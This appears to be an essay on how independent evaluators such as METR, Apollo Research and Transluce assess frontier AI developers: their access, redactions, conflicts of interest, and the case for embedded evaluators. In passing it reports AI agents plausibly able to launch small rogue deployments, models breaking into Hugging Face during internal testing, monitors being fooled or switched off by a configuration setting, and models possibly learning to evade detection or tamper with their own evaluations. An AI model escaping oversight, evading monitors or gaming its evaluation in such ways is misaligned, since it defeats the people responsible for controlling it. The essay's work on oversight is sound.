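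The levels make it easier to compare claims about access, but a developer could use them to justify giving very little. They can be read as treating black-box access with minimal information as appropriate for a minor update or a low-risk model. But outside testing is partly meant to check the judgement that an update is minor. Some arrangements also fall between the levels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had no reported access to the model's internal workings, which suggests AL1. However, it received the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, which is more than minimal information.

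### Developers' reasons for short windows

Charnock and colleagues set out the main objections to giving testers more access. Testers could leak trade secrets, unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to another, or misuse a version of the model that refuses nothing. They also take up staff time, and long evaluations can disrupt a release schedule. Charnock and colleagues respond that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and a staff member who deals with the assessors.

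Security is a better reason to limit what testers can access than to limit how long they have. After three days, a tester has probably seen much of what it could leak, and the developer can monitor the connection as well in the fourth week as in the first. Testing also takes the developer's staff time, but much of that presumably comes at the start, when engineers set up access and answer questions. Standard terms would reduce the negotiation needed.

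Competition is probably the strongest motive for short testing windows. The 2025 press reports described OpenAI as racing to release new models and stay ahead of rivals, and a developer that waits a month while others wait a week could lose customers. This pressure does not make the results of short tests more reliable, but it is a reason to set a common minimum. According to the list of timelines, at least 20 business days is appropriate under the EU Code for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. No window in the table was that long, although the first two predate the Code.

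Time pressure also affects developers' own tests. Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model used this way could tamper with its own evaluation.

Developers' best reason for short testing windows is that the final version may not exist until shortly before release. OpenAI told METR which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final only eight days before METR published its report. But testers can begin with an earlier version. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the released model. Developers could give testers access earlier and keep the last few days for this kind of confirmation.

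Even when outside testers get a long period before public release, they may start after the developer's own staff have begun using the model. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricts that use at first. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened through a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, however long, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is one argument for placing evaluators inside the company with continuous access.

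## METR's 2026 assessments of four companies and of Anthropic

In 2026 METR began to assess whole companies as well as single models. In May it published an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in November one of Anthropic alone. METR took no fee for either, but it still depended heavily on the companies, because it needed their permission to see the evidence and to publish anything they had not already made public.

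### METR's money and ties

METR runs on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. It has about 35 employees, according to Gyges's highly critical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). That is about $2 million per employee, so METR can pay its staff for some time without money from any developer. Few consultancies that evaluate programs for a ministry could pay their staff for as long without money from their clients.

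METR does accept access and free tokens, and has received both from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so accepting them is much like accepting cash. That is fair, but METR could use some of its $71 million to buy tokens for released models. It could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records, so it depends on the companies more for access than for tokens.

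METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Under the Yellow Book, this would be a familiarity threat. Gyges thinks that METR's wording understates the problem and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

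Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie, but that it recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. He suspects that the funders always expected the money to reach METR, but says he cannot prove it. Even if he is wrong, this is the kind of tie that USAID's disclosure form was meant to reveal, because a reasonable outsider would want to know about it.

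### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

Tests tied to a model's release miss the period before release when the developer's staff are already using the model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) therefore proposed to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first such report was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering February 16 to March 16.

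Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

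The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice rather than asking permission. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This is close to the development banks' rule that managers may comment on a report but not block it.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. These findings were unflattering to the four companies, but none of them could stop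 METR from publishing them.

These terms were better than the ones METR accepts for individual models. In June, about a month after the Frontier Risk Report came out, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the result. That assessment also relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. Readers therefore can't tell who controlled the wording of an assessment just from knowing that METR carried it out.

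### The option to leave silently

Any company could withdraw from the pilot without METR telling the public, until the company approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before seeking these approvals, so a company could apparently read METR's verdict on it and then withdraw.

METR's report is better evidence about the four companies it names than about frontier developers in general, because METR's terms would have kept readers from learning that a company had dropped out after reading its private report. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had dropped out this way, the report on the other four would have been accurate, but readers would have thought the industry safer than it was. There is no evidence that anything like this happened.

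METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It was asking four competitors to open their records to an outsider, without precedent, and some might have refused if they couldn't withdraw silently. The concession was reasonable for a pilot. For regular assessments, METR could name the participants at the start, so that companies could still leave but readers would notice.

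### What METR left out of the report

METR also conceded that its relationships with the companies affected smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so it accepted many that it might otherwise have disputed. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on abilities or safety, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company.

METR said it left out unflattering claims only when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A reader who commented on METR's newsletter dropped this condition and wrote that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. That makes the practice sound worse than METR's own account does, because a careful evaluator leaves weak and marginal claims out of any report.

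METR needed to be as strict with flattering claims as with critical ones. If it cut a doubtful sentence about poor monitoring at one company but kept an equally doubtful one praising another, the report would favour the companies even though every sentence in it was defensible. METR does not claim to have applied the same rule to both kinds of claim. It could check this next time by having someone outside the project read the drafts and list what METR cut.

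This is a mild form of what the LSE group called docility, which the group's survey was poorly suited to detect. METR noticed some of it in its own work and reported it publicly. METR still stands by its conclusions, and its account gives no sign that a company changed them.

Avoiding comparisons probably hurt readers more than the missing claims did. A government deciding which developer to inspect first would want to know whose monitoring was weakest, and the four companies would have had a stronger reason to improve if METR had ranked them.

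The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR wrote that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The statement is useful but narrow, because METR decided what counted as important and acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It implies that METR would have reached the same conclusions in public as in private, but the companies may still have cut a lot.

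### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second, narrower assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. During this period, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's.

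Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that although Anthropic could decline individual requests, it gave METR more access than METR had expected. For instance, METR learned when each unreleased model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place those models on the same timeline as publicly known ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

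The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (for example, by 19 points a year instead of 10). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

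Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The ratio also depends on Anthropic's pace before October 2025, and if that pace was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of which readers cannot see. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration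 by October 2026. If the contributions of AI and other causes simply add up, Anthropic would still have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and the experiment may find nothing. METR's willingness to discount its hosts' estimate is a small sign of competence.

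### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions.

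METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table shows readers what kinds of evidence exist, but they cannot see the numbers or judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from them.

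That matters more here than it would for a simple test score. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The METR team was not unanimous. Other experts might well interpret such ambiguous evidence differently, but Anthropic's redactions prevented them from assessing it.

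Anthropic said it aimed the redactions at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reported by the Associated Press and summarised by Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible, especially for algorithmic methods, and people who worry about a race between developers might also want the details kept secret. But the same reason could justify redacting nearly anything interesting about Anthropic's research, and the secrecy also protects the company's lead.

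Anthropic and METR could have followed UNEG's rule and agreed beforehand which categories of information to withhold, instead of giving the company a right over everything non-public. They could also let another evaluator, such as a government institute, read the unredacted report and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports it. The Joint Committee already recommends this kind of outside check for program evaluations. Anthropic would have to trust one more reader, but everyone else would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

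Anthropic also limited the questions METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving models' capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had good practical reasons, but a developer that presents itself as unusually careful would have much to lose from an unfavourable answer. METR told readers about the cancelled check, and few evaluators in the LSE study had a comparable way to do so.

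### The early warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers from its models. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR had read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

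In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's later estimate of "about twice as fast" does not settle the dispute, because it compares Anthropic's research speed with its past speed, while Anthropic was comparing its research with the same research done without AI. METR's central figures for October imply that research was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). If the overall rate were three times the old one and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the figure would be about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). The disagreement is therefore mostly about how a company should report an uncertain number that is close to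 a limit. METR's position is stronger, since an early warning is of little use if the company waits until it is sure.

Readers learned this nearly 12 weeks after Anthropic's public statement, and only because METR had seen both versions. An outsider without access would not have found the difference, even if fully independent of Anthropic.

### The two assessments on the six tests

| Test | Frontier Risk Report | November assessment of Anthropic |
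|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Mostly passes: METR explained the terms and how relationships affected its choices | Mostly passes: METR disclosed the free tokens, the redactions and one evaluator's job talks |
| Control of design | Partly passes: METR ran the process, but shaped it to keep companies on board | Partly passes: METR chose its methods, but Anthropic could refuse requests and dropped one check |
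| Control of the report | Partly passes: no company had a veto, but METR did not mark every cut | Partly passes: METR described the important cuts, but Anthropic could remove any non-public fact |
| Freedom to decline | Unclear: METR had no fee to lose, but had agreed to stay silent if a company left | Partly passes: METR could tell readers if its findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Protection from reprisal | Fails: companies could refuse to take part again | Fails: METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access |
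| Competence | Passes for a broad judgement of risk | Passes for the estimate, though METR relied on Anthropic's records |

METR's handling of one personal conflict of interest was close to what the Yellow Book calls for. A member of the November team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

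UN evaluators would probably have gone further. Under the guidelines by Duffy and colleagues, nobody should evaluate an organisation that is likely to hire them soon, so the evaluator would have left the team when the talks became serious. A reviewer can catch a biased calculation more easily than an interview question that an evaluator hoping to be hired chose not to ask. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy, but cases like this will recur because it recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the developers.

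### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges answers no to the question in his title. He wrote in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators such as METR with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has far too few people to watch a company with thousands of employees, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. A bank supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave.

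Gyges is right about authority, and METR had made a similar point in May, when it wrote that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". He also blames METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison, and a reader who had seen only Amodei's essay could have expected far more from METR than it can deliver.

Whether the team was too small depends on the task. Two and a half people were enough to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, given good records and eleven weeks. They could not have monitored everything the company did with its models in that time, and hiring more people with the new money would help only somewhat.

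Gyges's case is weakest where he treats close ties as proof that METR cannot be a meaningful check, because some of METR's published work on Anthropic is more critical than we would expect if those ties had made it compliant. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Risk Report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes how a METR researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors for AI agents "with modest effort", though monitoring the researcher's notes as well would have exposed the attack almost immediately.

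METR's headline finding in November, that Anthropic's research was accelerating, is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because it fitted what the company was telling the public. Amodei had already argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's remarks on the threshold and the redactions were less convenient for Anthropic, so they are better evidence of whether METR will criticise the company.

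METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report confirms that it sometimes held back, and its published criticism cannot show what it chose not to publish. In the development banks' terms, METR does fairly well on behavioural independence, because it has issued reports that a client would not have welcomed. It does badly on structural independence, because the companies it assesses decide what it can see and whether it can do another assessment.

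Anthropic has not so far punished METR for its criticism. Three months after the critical review in May, it let METR staff begin their eleven weeks inside the company, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Gyges's fear that METR must play nice or be thrown out has not come true yet. But Anthropic could become less welcoming of criticism, and METR has no publicly known contract to appeal to if that happens. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That would be cheap for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments, and readers could then judge its social and financial ties without relying only on what METR and Gyges say.

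## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company in March 2026. The case for embedding outside evaluators more widely grew stronger that July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before outside testers would normally have seen them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, so evaluators need to see how the company works. Within weeks of the break-in, the heads of several developers had said much the same.

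### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He saw them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Of the four, only Amodei committed his company to an ongoing arrangement.

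Charnock and colleagues give the most useful definition of employee-like access. The evaluator should see what the company's staff see when they do similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. Under this definition, someone who checks the monitoring of AI agents could read the monitoring team's logs and messages, but not the company's sales forecasts.

Earlier exercises had fallen well short of this. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But they could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when they found gaps.

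OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds the claim about the Accord plausible but suspects that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models) as participants. All four will look at models during training or internal use, stages that pre-release testing mostly misses.

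| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did, monitoring records |
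| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. This follows the approach OpenAI set out in September. Constantin reported that OpenAI wants assessors to examine "safety cases", which are structured arguments, made up of specific, testable claims, that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately.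 Apollo will publish two reports, which are to include the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR will set its own priorities within it. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and design new experiments during the study. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

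Transluce's pilot assessment inside OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

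Goodfire's assignment is mostly formative evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. For these reasons, OpenAI should not count Goodfire's help as an outside verdict on its safety, though the work is no less useful to OpenAI.

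### How far the access falls short

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can request more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This record is useful given what the LSE study found about who sets the questions.

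The critics NPR interviewed were most concerned about assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

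Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. She could tell Apollo's evaluators only after OpenAI knew that she wanted to talk, and she might well stay silent if she was worried about her job. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management, and list this among the risks to developers' confidential information. Such conversations would benefit readers of Apollo's reports, but the approval rule removes much of that benefit.

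Even if the engineer were on the list, Apollo could not publish what she said unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. This is reasonable, because an engineer can be wrong and a remark over lunch is poor evidence. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can also tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But the rule works best for facts that are usually documented. If the engineer said that managers had discouraged her from reporting the gap, Apollo might never find a document to confirm it.

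OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit the assessors. Employees also work under restrictions, and a security team would not normally let a new recruit read everything. But employees who assess risks can presumably message a colleague without asking permission, so the terms fall short of even the modest version of Altman's promise.

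The restrictions were already affecting the work by early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. In that case, a report of "no subversion found" would be worth little, and Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work would matter more than any of its test results.

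### The open letter's five conditions

On September 18, six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of outside testers, and the signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control, disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
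2. Developers admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and individual privacy.
4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding arrangements let evaluators trust that their money will continue.
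5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

Transluce announced its terms in enough detail to compare them with each condition.

| Condition | Met | Missed | Not stated in Transluce's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment from OpenAI | Editorial control is not full, because of limits on publication | Whether the two have other business |
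| Several viewpoints | OpenAI admitted four organisations with different skills | | Whether assessors may publish their disagreements |
| Transparency | Terms are public, and Transluce can go directly to a board committee | No published results on internal-only models; redaction requests can cover any non-public information | A time limit on redactions |
| No retaliation | Transluce has no fee to lose | | Protection from lawsuits, or from losing access after an unflattering report |
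| Employee-level access | | Transluce itself says that it does not have this | Private conversations with staff |

The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the most serious shortfall. Developers and testers justify embedding evaluators largely by citing the risks of models that only the company's staff can use. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model, it cannot publish that result, though it may publish a less serious finding about a model already on sale. OpenAI's older Supplier contract leaves a similar gap.

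Transluce will still give its complete findings, including the missing results, to a group outside OpenAI's management, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise disputes over access or redactions with the committee. The development banks' evaluators report to a board too, but that board also protects their jobs and budget, whereas OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides what they can see.

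Apollo's terms on redaction are better in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This term is close to the letter's standard, provided that someone other than OpenAI can judge whether a request breaks this term.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before his organisation announced terms that fall short of it. This suggests weak bargaining power more than hypocrisy, since Transluce was open about the gap. Transluce also stands to lose the assessment planned for 2027, and that assessment would break UNDP's rule on future work.

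### The case for keeping a distance

An evaluator who works among the people she is judging learns more, but she may also come to think as they do. Even an agreement that met all five conditions would not solve this harder problem, which evaluators have argued about for half a century.

Michael Scriven, who coined the terms formative and summative evaluation, made the best-known case for keeping evaluators at a distance. His 1972 essay *Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation* proposed that evaluators avoid learning a program's official aims. Instead, they would look for all its effects, intended or not, and judge them against the needs of the people concerned. An evaluator who knows that the labour ministry's training scheme is meant to get people into work will measure employment, but she may overlook trainees leaving college courses to attend, or local firms replacing paid staff with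 trainees.

Scriven thought that knowing a program's aims could contaminate an evaluation, because it directs the evaluator's attention to the intended effects and makes others seem secondary. Learning the aims also means spending time with the program's managers, who have their own view of what matters. His model was closer to consumer testing, in which a magazine measures how well washing machines wash and how often they break, and has little reason to ask what the manufacturer intended.

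The most persuasive part of his argument concerns biases that nobody notices. An evaluator can report a threat or a rewritten paragraph, but not an assumption she picked up over months of shared lunches, because by then it seems like common sense. Disclosure and personal honesty do not help much here. For example, if a company's safety team has long regarded a kind of misbehaviour as harmless, an evaluator who sits beside them may stop recording it.

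Critics of goal-free evaluation replied that an evaluator who ignores the program's aims will substitute her own, and that the purpose of a job-training scheme, for example, is hard to hide. The second objection is weaker for a general-purpose AI model, which has no single aim and whose worst effects are likely to be ones its developer did not intend.

### The case for involvement

Michael Quinn Patton worried instead that officials were ignoring evaluations. In the 1970s he and his colleagues studied what had happened to 20 evaluations of US federal health programs, interviewing the evaluators and the officials who had received the reports. What Patton called the personal factor best explained whether anyone used a report. This was the presence of a particular person or group who cared about the evaluation and wanted its answers. His book *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, first published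 in 1978, therefore tells evaluators to identify the intended users at the start and involve them in choosing questions and methods.

A distant evaluator's findings can be correct but lead to no changes. Patton's approach also improves accuracy, because people who run a program can explain why a number is odd before the evaluator builds a finding on it. For example, during its work at Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single setting could make the company's system misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents and become much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester sending questions to the finished model would not have found it.

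David Fetterman went further in his 1993 presidential address to the American Evaluation Association, in which he promoted empowerment evaluation. In this approach, staff and participants evaluate their own program, with the evaluator as their coach. They agree on their mission, rate how well they are doing, and plan improvements. Fetterman argued that people often judge their own program more harshly than an outsider would, because they know its faults and want it to work. Scriven accepted that helping people evaluate themselves may be valuable, but objected that it does not give anyone else an independent judgement.

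Fetterman's view is of some use to AI companies. An engineer may know of weaknesses that an outsider would need months to find, and an evaluator could help her team look for such weaknesses systematically. But Fetterman designed his method largely for communities and programs that had little power over how others judged them. AI developers already control the evidence and write their own accounts of it, so they have little need for an evaluator to help them make their views heard.

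### What each view predicts for embedded evaluators

If Scriven is right, embedded teams' reports will over time use more of the company's own categories and find fewer problems that its staff had not already named. If Patton is right, embedded teams will find more specific faults than outside testers do, and the company will fix more of them. Both could easily happen at once, since an evaluator could improve the company's monitors each month while becoming less able to see that the company is monitoring the wrong thing.

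Outsiders could check some of this if evaluators recorded, for each finding, whether staff already knew of the problem and whether the company later fixed it. The pilots are too short to show a trend, but a record over two or three years might show one. A fall in surprising findings could also mean that the company had become safer, and a fresh team would have to examine the same systems to tell the difference.

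The November agreements already contain a mild version of the dispute. Apollo will test claims framed around subversion, which keeps its work relevant to OpenAI's decisions but steers attention towards that danger. METR's freedom to search within a training run is closer to Scriven's idea. OpenAI could go further with little effort by giving another team a sample of the same records without telling it what the company's tests were looking for. That team could work on site with the data and still avoid hearing the company's explanations until it had written down its own.

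The two sides disagree less once the purpose of the work is clear. For formative work such as Goodfire's, Patton's argument is stronger because the company's researchers are the intended users and can tell whether the advice helps. Scriven's concern matters more when a report is meant to reassure the public. The most involved evaluators should probably not write the overall judgement in such a report, and a colleague who never worked at the company could write it from their evidence.

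### How other inspectors avoid capture

Regulators have long placed inspectors inside the businesses they oversee, and have had to deal with "capture", in which an inspector comes to serve the business's interests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits each to seven years at one site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years.

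Nuclear inspectors also have the kind of access that Altman promised. Federal rules require a plant to give them immediate, unfettered access equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI who has to clear a conversation in advance is in nearly the opposite position.

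Rotation alone does not prevent capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors were too deferential, and quoted one employee who had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If capture can happen that fast, a limit of five years, or even four months, is too long to prevent it.

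Evaluators may also go easy on a host company because they hope to work there. This risk arose during the November assessment, when a METR evaluator discussed a job at Anthropic. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule, but they propose cooling-off periods mainly to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a developer's competitors, which would protect the developer. To protect readers of the report, the waiting period would also have to cover jobs at the host company.

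Developers' approval of individual evaluators, which OpenAI requires for Transluce, has some precedent in nuclear inspection. States must consent to each inspector whom the International Atomic Energy Agency designates, partly to protect industrial secrets. But the agency's right to inspect comes from a treaty, and the agency keeps that right when a state rejects one inspector. An AI evaluator has no such right, so a developer could withhold approval to keep out the people most likely to criticise it.

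### What rotation would cost

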